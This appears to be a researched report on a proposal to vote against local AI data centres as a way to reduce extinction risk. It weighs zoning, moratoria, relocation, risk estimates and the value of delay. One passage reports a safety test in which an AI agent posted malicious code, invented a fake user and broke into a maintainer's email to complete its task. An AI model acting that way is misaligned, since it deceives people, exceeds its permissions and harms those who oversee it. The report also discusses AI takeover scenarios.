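# Voting against AI data centres to reduce the risk of human extinction

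## What the proposal asks citizens to do

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity have proposed that citizens commit to voting against data-centre projects where they live, give the danger of extinction as their reason, and persuade others to make the same commitment. The proposal brings a worry that for years was held mainly by researchers and people on internet forums into the many American planning disputes over data centres, most of which are about issues such as electricity bills and water.

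A data centre is a building full of computers. Most of those at issue here are very large. A "hyperscale" data centre holds thousands of servers and often covers more than a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to keep such buildings out. It needs land, electricity, cooling, fibre-optic cable and chips, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. The computers do two kinds of AI work: training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both use compute, the computing power available for AI, but they need not happen in the same place. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about data centres and takes the extinction worry seriously, thinks the most advanced models are trained at perhaps a dozen campuses. If he is right, a data centre planned near any given town is more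 likely to serve users than to train one of those models.

The argument that AI could kill everyone starts from the claim that evolution produced human intelligence out of ordinary matter, so nothing in principle stops engineers from building a machine that can do what a human mind does, and more. Human intelligence has reshaped the planet over the past 10,000 years or so, mostly with little regard for other animals. Masley fears that AIs could develop their own goals and pursue them with about as much regard for people as builders have for ants. In a 2023 essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can learn from a failed first attempt with most technologies, but that a failed first attempt at controlling a superhuman intelligence would kill everyone. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign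 group ControlAI, quote the best-known warning from experts in the field: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Well-informed people still disagree sharply about how likely any of this is.

### The decisions within reach

Residents can oppose a data centre at every step of its approval, whereas nobody outside an AI company gets a vote on whether the company trains a model. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) points out that the developer of a data centre has to apply for planning permission, secure the right zoning, get a permit for its water and win the support of elected politicians.

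The first obstacle for a developer is usually zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. If the rules for a plot do not allow a data centre, the developer has to ask the council or county board, whose vote is binding, to rezone it. Maxx Kossof, vice president of investment at a Chicago developer, said in Fortune (2026) that having electricity for a site can be "futile because you might not get the zoning".

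A locality can also require a conditional use permit. The developer applies to the zoning board, which attaches conditions and can revoke the permit if the owner breaks them. *Local Interventions*, a set of recommendations from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, suggests that boards reject applications that conflict with the locality's own goals, such as its plans for water, energy, economic development or public health. It does not list preventing human extinction among those goals. Citizens may vote for any reason, but a board that refused a permit because AI might cause human extinction would probably expose itself to a lawsuit. Officials who share that fear will normally have to base a refusal on the locality's own rules.

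Councils can also stop many projects at once with a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building new data centres. Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* (2026) describes a halt that would begin on adoption and last 365 days, with a possible six-month extension and a public hearing within the first 60 days. Residents sent the council more than 96,000 emails. Common Dreams reported that the council passed the moratorium 9–0, together with a resolution to study the effects of data centres. Only the moratorium binds developers. A moratorium can also lead to lasting restrictions. Groton, Connecticut, halted data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

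In all of these cases, the voters are officials. Citizens seldom vote on data centres themselves, but residents of Monterey Park, California, voted to ban them from the city. TechRadar's *Who wouldn't want a large-scale industrial polluter sitting in their backyard?* describes it as the first city to do so. US voters faced further ballot measures in November 2026. It is worth reading the ballot paper closely, because a measure that changes the local code has the force of law, while an advisory referendum only shows officials what the public thinks.

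More often, citizens vote for or against the people who decide. Roach reports in *Small Missouri town ousts half its city council* that voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out half the council after it approved a $6 billion data centre. The result is binding in that the councillors lose their jobs, but it does not in itself cancel an approval they have already given. Local Progress advises officials that their powers are clearest before approval.

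Some votes have no legal force. The city council of Ypsilanti, Michigan, passed a resolution declaring that it "strongly opposes" a data centre planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, according to 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*. The township fighting the same project adopted a binding measure, a 365-day halt on supplying water to data centres while it studied the effect on the community's supply. 404 Media's *We Will Fight to Our Very Last Breath* reports that the university responded by threatening to sue for unlawful discrimination.

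Even a binding refusal can be reversed. In Saline Township, also in Michigan, both the planning commission and the township board voted against a data centre for Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's building programme. Fortune (2026) reported that the developer and the landowners sued, the township settled, and construction began. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month ban on data-centre development, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. State law can also limit what a town may do, and states rather than towns generally regulate electricity utilities.

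### Three commitments

"Vote against data centres" therefore has to cover more than the rare ballot with a data centre on it. Stated exactly, the proposal asks a citizen to do the following:

1. Vote against every AI data-centre project where you live, directly if there is a ballot on it and otherwise by voting against officials who would approve it.
2. Give as your reason the extinction argument: a data centre should be opposed because the AI it supports could lead to human extinction.
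3. Persuade other people to make these same three commitments.

The third item asks citizens to recruit people who will also recruit others, which sets the proposal apart from ordinary canvassing. Someone who persuades ten neighbours to vote no has found ten votes. If those neighbours also promise to find more people, the recruiting can in principle continue without the person who started it.

The first item does not distinguish between training and inference. A narrower rule might oppose only the campuses that train the most advanced models, but the broader rule is easier to follow. A resident reading a planning application often cannot tell which kind of work the computers will do, and an owner can change the use of a building later.

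The definition excludes a resident who votes no because the cooling system would draw on a strained water supply, and who has never thought about superintelligence. That ballot counts as much as one cast to reduce extinction risk, but the resident has promised nothing, and a developer who came back with a design that used hardly any water might well win their vote. The definition probably also excludes most of the people now fighting data centres, since the most common worries in recent polling, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, are environmental harm, costs and Big Tech moving in nearby.

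A harder case is the voter who accepts the extinction argument but still votes yes, reasoning that if the town refuses, the developer will build in the next county, perhaps under weaker rules. There is evidence for this. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* mentions a developer that met resistance in Memphis and moved its project across the state line. Asterisk notes that when Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, companies kept building elsewhere in the region. This report uses "relocation" to mean that a blocked project, or its compute, is built somewhere else.

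Still, a believer who votes yes because the project would otherwise relocate doesn't meet the definition, since the first commitment has no exception for relocation. This is reasonable, because if believers in every county voted yes on the ground that the next county would take the project anyway, every county would take it, and their expectations about each other would prove correct. But this argument only works if many counties vote no, and no single town can know whether they will. AI Now, looking at the same collective action problem, concludes that the remedy is a federal moratorium.

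Some people may sign up, vote against data centres at every opportunity and explain why when asked, but never try to recruit anyone else. Most such pledges probably end this way, because human extinction is an awkward subject to raise with neighbours.

By the definition, such a person has kept two commitments but broken the third, which is to ask other people. Asking others was supposed to make the other two commitments matter, because a single vote very rarely decides an election. Someone who asks twenty neighbours and persuades none of them has come closer to doing what the proposal asks, since nobody can promise that other people will agree.

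### Where the idea came from

No single manifesto stands behind the three commitments. The parts come from different people, some of whom would not sign up to the whole.

The comparison with neighbourhood opposition goes back at least to October 2023, when Clare (2023) posted *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Clare observed that NIMBYs ("not in my backyard"), residents who resist building near their homes, seldom say they are against houses. They ask for affordable houses, or houses that don't harm birds, and those demands are hard to argue against. The second commitment asks citizens to do nearly the reverse and state their alarming reason openly.

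On 9 June 2024, freedomandutility (2024) moved the discussion on the same forum from tactics to buildings, asking in *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?* whether anyone had looked into using NIMBYism to restrict the number of data centres. The two-sentence post drew two replies. In one, GoodHorse413 called the idea "rather silly", arguing that demand for data centres is so high that AI companies would just pay more, and that using zoning to keep them out would be like using it to make Elon Musk homeless. GoodHorse413 added that almost any large building can house a data centre, and that location matters less for data centres than for homes.

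That reply's point about money is much weaker than its point about location, which Memphis and Singapore both support. A rich company can outbid other buyers for land, but it cannot lawfully buy a rezoning vote, which is why Kossof worries about sites that have power but no permission.

A more concrete version of the idea appeared two years later on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In June 2026 supporters of Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York, were texting and calling their friends to get out the vote. A LessWrong contributor backed that effort but thought its effect would be limited, because Bores would be in the minority party in a Congress that gets little done. Many people were already angry about data centres, and the contributor suggested joining them. The contributor did not think a data-centre moratorium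 was good policy in itself, but would accept one if it strengthened the bloc of people opposed to AI and if those worried about extinction had a say in what it contained.

Citizens might get a county that is drafting a data-centre ban to add a clause forbidding AI companies to release untested models there. The contributor imagined suggesting this to a relative who is a county commissioner, and persisting even if the relative objected that such matters are for the state to decide, because the aim was to get people thinking about what an untested model is. State ballot measures could include a similar clause, and even a measure that failed would put the message before many voters.

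This is rather clever as publicity, but it looks legally weak. The local powers that Local Progress lists (land use, water, noise, tax breaks and some energy rules) do not cover the software a company may offer, and a weak clause gives a developer's lawyers one more thing to challenge.

A commenter in the discussion of *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* defended keeping the reason plain. The commenter called the step from "it might kill everyone" to "shut it down" a pretty good belief, and thought people were right to resist attempts to talk them out of it. In the commenter's view, an expert who tells a crowd that banning data centres is irrelevant, because only a far more drastic measure would work, comes across as unwilling to go through the intermediate steps. The commenter offered this only as an intuition about crowds.

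The commitment to recruit others is the hardest to attribute to anyone. Neither the 2024 question nor the 2026 plan includes a request to promise a vote and then collect promises from others. The closest request is to call friends in Manhattan in support of Bores. Political organisers routinely ask each supporter to recruit another and have developed models for this, so the idea most likely came from them.

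### What the proposal leaves out

Opposition to data centres on local grounds is a far bigger movement than opposition based on extinction risk. Waging Nonviolence reported that more than 500 organisations from 47 states had joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition by the summer of 2026. Someone who objects to the noise or the power bill can accept a quieter building, a better electricity tariff or a site further away. None of these would satisfy a voter moved by the extinction argument, because the computers would still do the same work.

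The difference matters to critics who share the fear of extinction. Masley thinks that much of what the public believes about data centres and water is misleading, and wants people in AI safety not to spread it. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, raises a related worry that a moratorium would tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-populist politics. These objections apply more to the alliance that the LessWrong contributor suggested in June than to the three commitments, because a voter who gives extinction as the reason doesn't need a doubtful statistic about water.

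Leahy and Alfour propose a different remedy, an international treaty banning superintelligence. It would include mutual inspection and take effect only once enough countries had joined. They reject a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, partly because companies could build abroad or get more out of the computers they already have. Their treaty would forbid building superintelligence anywhere, while a local vote stops a single data centre. A citizen can consistently want both. A national halt, such as the one Sanders (2026) proposed in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, lies between the two in scope.

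Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a "tempting shortcut" and argues that the real work is building democratic oversight of how AI develops.

The proposal relies only on lawful votes and persuasion, and it excludes sabotage and violence. Stop AI, a protest group, goes further and has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains the group's plan to argue in court that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. Such blockades are nonviolent, but they are not among the proposal's three commitments. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* found that after one physical attack, AI safety insiders condemned it while some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated. The article suggests that experts had raised the alarm before building a coalition broad enough to turn people's fear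 and anger into politics. Voting against a data centre is one of the few political outlets open to frightened people with no technical training.

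## The argument from a local vote to extinction risk

There are two quite different ways to get from a vote on a building to the survival of humanity. The compute route is the argument that blocked data centres reduce compute and so slow dangerous AI. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a real risk of human extinction.
2. Companies need large data centres to build it.
3. Local votes can stop those data centres.
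4. Companies do not replace the projects that voters stop.
5. The resulting delay lowers the risk of extinction.

The political route is the argument that data-centre votes build public pressure for laws on AI itself. It has four:

1. Votes against data centres show that the public opposes AI.
2. Politicians respond to that opposition.
3. Their response reaches frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and not just the buildings.
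4. The resulting laws lower the risk of extinction.

Either argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, if companies rebuild every blocked project in another state, the compute argument fails, no matter how dangerous AI is or how many towns vote no. An argument can also be unlikely to hold even when each premise is likely. If someone thinks each of the five compute premises is 70% likely, given the earlier ones, they should put the chance that all five are true at about 17%.

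Evidence against one route often doesn't weaken the other. When a developer moves a project across a state line, the world has as much compute as before, but other politicians will have noticed that councillors lost their seats over it. A ban that narrowly fails at the ballot stops no construction but may still frighten a legislator. Conversely, if a legislature answers public anger with cheaper electricity and does nothing about the models, the political route fails, but any campus that voters blocked still doesn't get built.

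The two routes share some weak points. The political route also depends on AI being dangerous, since a law can't reduce a risk that doesn't exist. Many of the proposed laws would work by slowing AI down, so they too depend on delay being useful. A reader who rejects the danger or the value of delay has reason to reject most of both arguments.

### How likely extinction is

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). On a podcast about a week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions, according to *OpenAI board member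 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen.

An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own control what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover or soon after it, but he also thinks people could survive one.

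Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning neural network pioneer for whom the lectures are named, told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared the task to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much larger.

Many others have given numerical estimates of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects the figures below from Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives those from Irving and Williams. The survey figure is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

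| Who | Figure | Of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction | not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year |
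| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | not stated |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey (median) | 5% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | not stated |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they concern different events over different periods, and one assumes that governments do nothing. Nobody calculated them from past cases, because there are none. Axios notes that people inside an AI lab may say "10%" to mean that they are enormously uncertain, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

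The survey is the best guide to what ordinary AI researchers thought, though it is now three years old. The median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Some researchers dislike the whole exercise. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complains that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism for it. A team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers something more open: what worries you most about AI? Only about 3% named existential risk, well behind misuse and misinformation, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

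Karanam presents this as a correction to the alarming headlines, but the two surveys are compatible. Somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. Opinion has probably also shifted since then. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

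Some distinguished people are sceptical that AI will cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about it (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI already does real harm and that fantasies about the end of the world have made matters worse. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he tells readers not to worry about extinction within five years. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) he separates AI safety from AI doom. His essay followed a bad-tempered exchange of open letters with the blogger Scott Alexander, who called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On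 AI* (2026).

Hinton starts from much the same observation as Pinker, that being intelligent is different from wanting what humans want, and finds it alarming. If a brilliant machine can have any goal, it could threaten people just because they stand in the way of that goal, without any wish to dominate them. Christiano's example in Toronto came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public site to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the request and broke into the maintainer's email.

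An incident like this shows that AI agents will sometimes deceive people who obstruct them, but not that a future system could kill everyone, which no present evidence could settle. But the first premise is only that the risk is real. Leading developers of the technology have given figures of 10% and up, and the median from a broad sample of their colleagues is 5%, so it would take unusual confidence to call the risk negligible. LeCun has that confidence, and anyone who shares it can reject the argument at this premise.

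### What extra time could buy

Delaying AI is useful only if someone makes use of the extra time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense for this reason. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of more capable models. Today's models can do both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

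The time could also be used to pass laws, which is slow, and to agree treaties, which is slower. Amodei wants the public to have a say in how society uses AI. Another use is verification, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company for this, with roughly the access of an employee. Labs could also use the time to improve their security. Christiano thinks they are so easy to steal from that they should stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this, which would take months and possibly a year.

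In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the case for pacing into an outline for legislation. One proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it.

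Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei wants far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably also require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement.

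The same post considers Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, the first long stage of training. Lifland's group estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though they suspect the true figure is a little higher. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, because it limits the use of new models in that research. A town that holds up a data centre for a year therefore delays dangerous AI by less than a year, and the delay may be very short.

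### Why delay might not help

One objection is that a halt leads to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. While companies wait for permission to build, researchers keep finding better methods. Once the halt ends, a company can combine those methods with new computers and advance quickly, leaving everyone else less time to notice trouble than steady progress would have given them. This objection applies less to blocking data centres than to banning training, because under a training ban companies could keep filling buildings with chips to use when the ban ended. Blocking data centres prevents this, but it doesn't stop researchers from improving algorithms.

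Local votes could also slow down careful developers while careless ones gain ground. Amodei's main reason for refusing to stop is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Christiano raises a worse possibility, that if the labs slowed down later for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Local votes seem especially vulnerable to this objection because they bind companies only where residents get a vote. They might shrink the lead that Amodei would like to use for safety work. Lifland answers that an American pause would show China that the United States is serious, but a county zoning board's decision could hardly show that.

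Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to six million deaths that AI would have prevented. Since about 8.3 billion people are alive, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.07 percentage points to save more of them than that on average. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the figure rises to about 0.36 points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects researchers to use the year well could easily expect a reduction that large, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million could not, because the whole risk is smaller than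 the reduction needed.

### Yudkowsky's case for law

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does, and sees less value in local bans. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that a ban only works if it applies everywhere, because superintelligence can kill people from a data centre on the other side of the planet. AI companies are not short of land. Keeping data centres out of a state may hold down its electricity prices for a while, but it "won't stop the end of the world".

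He also argues that opposing AI differs from most causes because partial success doesn't bring a proportionate benefit. Blocking one coal-fired power station leaves the world a little cooler than it would have been. But shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because in his view everyone would still die, slightly later. The delay wouldn't even be 5%, since research doesn't speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

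He wants a treaty that gathers the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. States would enforce it, as a last resort by destroying a rogue data centre with conventional weapons. Most of the essay argues against private violence, which he condemns as wrong and useless. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. Many people in the 1940s and 1950s expected every country to get them, but the great powers managed to slow their spread even though they hated each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise holds that halting the race would require the participation of all the relevant companies and governments. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the arms treaties of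 the Cold War.

Even a short delay can be worthwhile, though Yudkowsky is surely right that delay merely postpones the disaster unless it leads to something that prevents it. Suppose that governments will agree on an effective treaty at some unknown date, and that somebody will build superintelligence at another. Each day of delay then has a small chance of being the day that lets the treaty come first, just as each vote has a small chance of deciding an election. If governments aren't moving towards such a treaty, nobody will use the time that the compute route gains, so it needs something like the political route to succeed alongside it.

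The essay also contains a small piece of evidence for the political route. Supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky what he thought of it, and he told them that a data centre abroad would be just as deadly. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have had any effect. The ban remained a proposal, but its scope grew from data centres in one country to the worldwide supply of compute.

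### What one vote is worth

The premises of the compute route fit into a single formula. For one vote:

*reduction in extinction risk = chance of being pivotal × chance the project is truly prevented × delay caused × risk reduction per unit of delay*

A pivotal vote is a single vote that changes the outcome of an election. A project is "truly prevented" only if it neither moves elsewhere nor comes back after a lawsuit. "Delay" means the delay to dangerous AI, which can be far shorter than the delay to any one project, as the six-week pretraining pause shows.

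Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 5,000 people vote on a data centre, and a good forecast gives the No side 50% of the vote, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The chance that one more No vote decides the result is roughly *f*/2*N*, where *N* is the number of voters and *f* is the height of the forecast's bell curve at 50%, which here is about 8. The chance is therefore about 8 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,250.

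Suppose next that a No result has a one-in-ten chance of truly preventing the project, that preventing it delays dangerous AI by one day, and that a year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or about 0.0027 points a day. When all the estimates are multiplied together, the vote lowers the risk by about two in a billion. With 8.3 billion people alive, this is equivalent to saving about 18 lives.

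An estimate of 18 lives saved by one vote is suspiciously high. If the delay is an hour instead of a day, the estimate drops below one life. If delay mostly helps careless developers, the last term is negative and the same vote leads to 18 deaths. The estimate depends on guesses, and the one about delay is probably the least reliable. The formula also assumes that twice the delay does twice the good, which Yudkowsky would deny.

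The first term is much smaller when the result is not close. If the forecast gives the No side 30%, with the same standard deviation, the chance that one vote decides the matter falls to about 1 in 3.7 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than before.

A campaigner in a lopsided town can affect the result much more than a lone voter can. If a campaign persuades 1,000 of the 5,000 voters to switch to No, the forecast No share rises to 50% and the chance of winning goes from almost nothing to about a half. On average, each converted voter adds 1 in 2,000 to the chance of winning, more than a thousand times what the lone vote adds. The first few conversions do almost nothing unless others follow. So in a lopsided town, nearly all of the proposal's value comes from its third commitment.

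Getting a question onto the ballot can be worth even more. Suppose a council is about to approve a data centre that 70% of residents oppose. The residents have no vote on the project unless there is a referendum, which they would almost certainly win by too wide a margin for any single vote to matter. The outcome therefore depends on whether volunteers collect enough signatures to force a referendum, where the law allows it. If one volunteer's weekends of collecting raise the chance of getting enough signatures by two percentage points, that work does about 25 times as much as a vote in the evenly split town.

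### Tiny chances and vast stakes

A sceptic will say that this kind of reasoning can make almost any act seem like a duty, because it multiplies a minute probability by eight billion lives, or by all the people who might ever live. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an astronomically large reward in return for your wallet, and because the stranger can always promise more, handing it over always has the higher expected value.

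One vote in the example has little effect partly because thousands of people are voting. That is true of every election, and few people think it makes voting irrational. A fair test is to ask what would happen if everyone voted against data centres. If 1,000 towns turned theirs down, then on the same invented figures, 100 of the refusals would hold, dangerous AI would arrive 100 days later, and the risk of extinction would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. That would be a worthwhile achievement for a political movement, and very different from what the mugger promises.

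But the test works only if the other figures are roughly right, however large the stakes are. Yudkowsky makes this point in arguing against violence, saying that killing puppies will not cure your child's cancer, however sure you are of the diagnosis. Likewise, if companies rebuild every blocked project elsewhere, a vote has no chance of preventing one altogether, and multiplying that zero chance by eight billion lives still gives zero. If there is no evidence about one of the figures, a tiny positive guess is no better founded than a tiny negative one, and multiplying either by the world's population gives a large but meaningless number.

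Vast stakes would also favour many other acts, such as ringing a senator about a treaty, so a high estimate of the value of voting does not show that voting is the best use of an evening. But voting takes little time or effort, and a person who thinks it has a modest chance of doing good can justify it without astronomical numbers. Winning the vote has larger downsides. A town that turns away a data centre may give up tax revenue and construction jobs, and some of the people who lose them will think the risk of extinction is nonsense.

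## Whether blocking data centres slows dangerous AI

When a town votes down a data centre, the developer still has money, customers and often chips on order. It can give up, build somewhere else, or fit more computers into buildings that already have permission. AI companies lose compute only if the developer gives up and the project would otherwise have gone ahead.

Many announced data centres would not have been built even if nobody had opposed them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, warns that newcomers often publicise enormous campuses very early, sometimes before ordering the equipment that takes longest to arrive. One example is Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus announced by Energy Abundance, which planned to launch 300 megawatts of it in 2026. Residents who defeat a project like that may have stopped one that had barely progressed beyond its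 announcement.

### Moving, paying and squeezing in

Supporters and opponents of data centres agree that blocked projects tend to move. Bauschard, in *The Case for Building Data Centers in Your Community*, expects a project rejected by one county to go to the next county, then the next state, and eventually federal land, the Gulf, Asia or orbit. AI Now Institute, which wants a national halt, finds that developers target neighbouring districts with weaker protections. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* calls governments' control over data centres "largely an illusion", because another state will build what the first one refuses.

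Masley explains that moving is easy because a data centre for training mostly needs power and empty land, and America has a lot of both. In 2028, all data-centre buildings together will take up about as much space as Disney World. When one county rejects a project, others are usually competing for it, and he has the impression that the big AI companies mostly go elsewhere instead of fighting. They also seem to spend little of their revenue on countering the backlash, which he takes as a sign that it doesn't worry them much.

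A company can also pay to make itself more welcome. In August 2026, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*, Georgia's utility regulator approved a deal in which Georgia Power will add 3.2 gigawatts of generating capacity for a data centre that OpenAI plans in Effingham County, and OpenAI will cover the full infrastructure costs. This partly addresses residents' fears about their electricity bills. It is also affordable, because the computers in a large AI data centre usually cost more than everything around them, and opening sooner lets the company start earning sooner.

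Existing buildings can take some of the computers too. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that the chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for inference to telecoms companies and to sites that rent out space for computers, on the grounds that new AI data centres take too long to build. SambaNova has an interest in believing this, but inference does divide easily among many small sites. *Resolved*, a briefing for debaters, points out that a moratorium covering only new sites also lets companies expand the campuses they already have.

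Access to power makes a data centre site hard to replace. Little land is available where a utility can deliver several hundred megawatts next year, so a developer who loses a site with a grid connection may wait years for another. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state finishes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). A freeze like that can delay construction more than a large number of zoning refusals, because a developer cannot avoid it by buying another site in the state.

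The effect of a block also depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. If chipmakers sell every chip they can make and there is spare room to plug them in, blocking a building only changes where the chips go. If powered buildings are scarcer, some chips sit unused until they are obsolete, and each blocked building reduces the world's usable compute. SambaNova's pitch suggests that buildings are short in at least some places. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, concludes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that people who want to stop AI need to target the chips. He has a point about practicality, because very few factories make advanced AI chips, while thousands of counties could host the buildings.

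### Hours, days or months

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the estimate, says Narayanan assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley thinks this is pretty unrealistic, and the delay would be even shorter if some of them were.

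A simple formula shows how a large-sounding restriction can lead to such a small delay. Suppose the world's compute grows *g*-fold each year, and blocked projects permanently remove a share *s* of it. The world then has only 1 − *s* times the compute it would have had, and has to wait until growth makes up the difference. If the wait is *d* years, then *g*^*d* × (1 − *s*) = 1, which gives:

*delay = ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln(g) years*

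Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If total computing power grows at the same rate and blocking data centres removes 5% of it, the world reaches any given level about 20 days later. If developers rebuild four-fifths of the lost capacity elsewhere, the loss is 1% and the delay is about four days.

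The delay from blocking a single campus shrinks as the world's compute grows. A campus that would have held 5% of the world's compute this year would have held only 2% of next year's total and 0.8% of the total the year after, so the delay from losing it falls from 20 days to eight and then to three. To keep the world's compute permanently 5% lower than it would otherwise be, opponents would have to block 5% of everything that companies build every year.

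The formula also allows a rough check of Narayanan's figure of 5 to 10 hours, which at 2.5-fold annual growth corresponds to losing between 0.05% and 0.1% of the world's compute. If half of all new compute goes to the United States, an average state gets a fiftieth of that half, and none of it moves elsewhere when the state bans data centres, then the ban blocks 1% of new compute. New compute makes up 60% of the total after a year of such growth, so the ban removes about 0.6% of the total and causes a delay of about 58 hours. That is about six to twelve times Narayanan's figure, but less than three days. A ban in a state with far more data centres than average would cause a longer delay, at least until developers found other sites.

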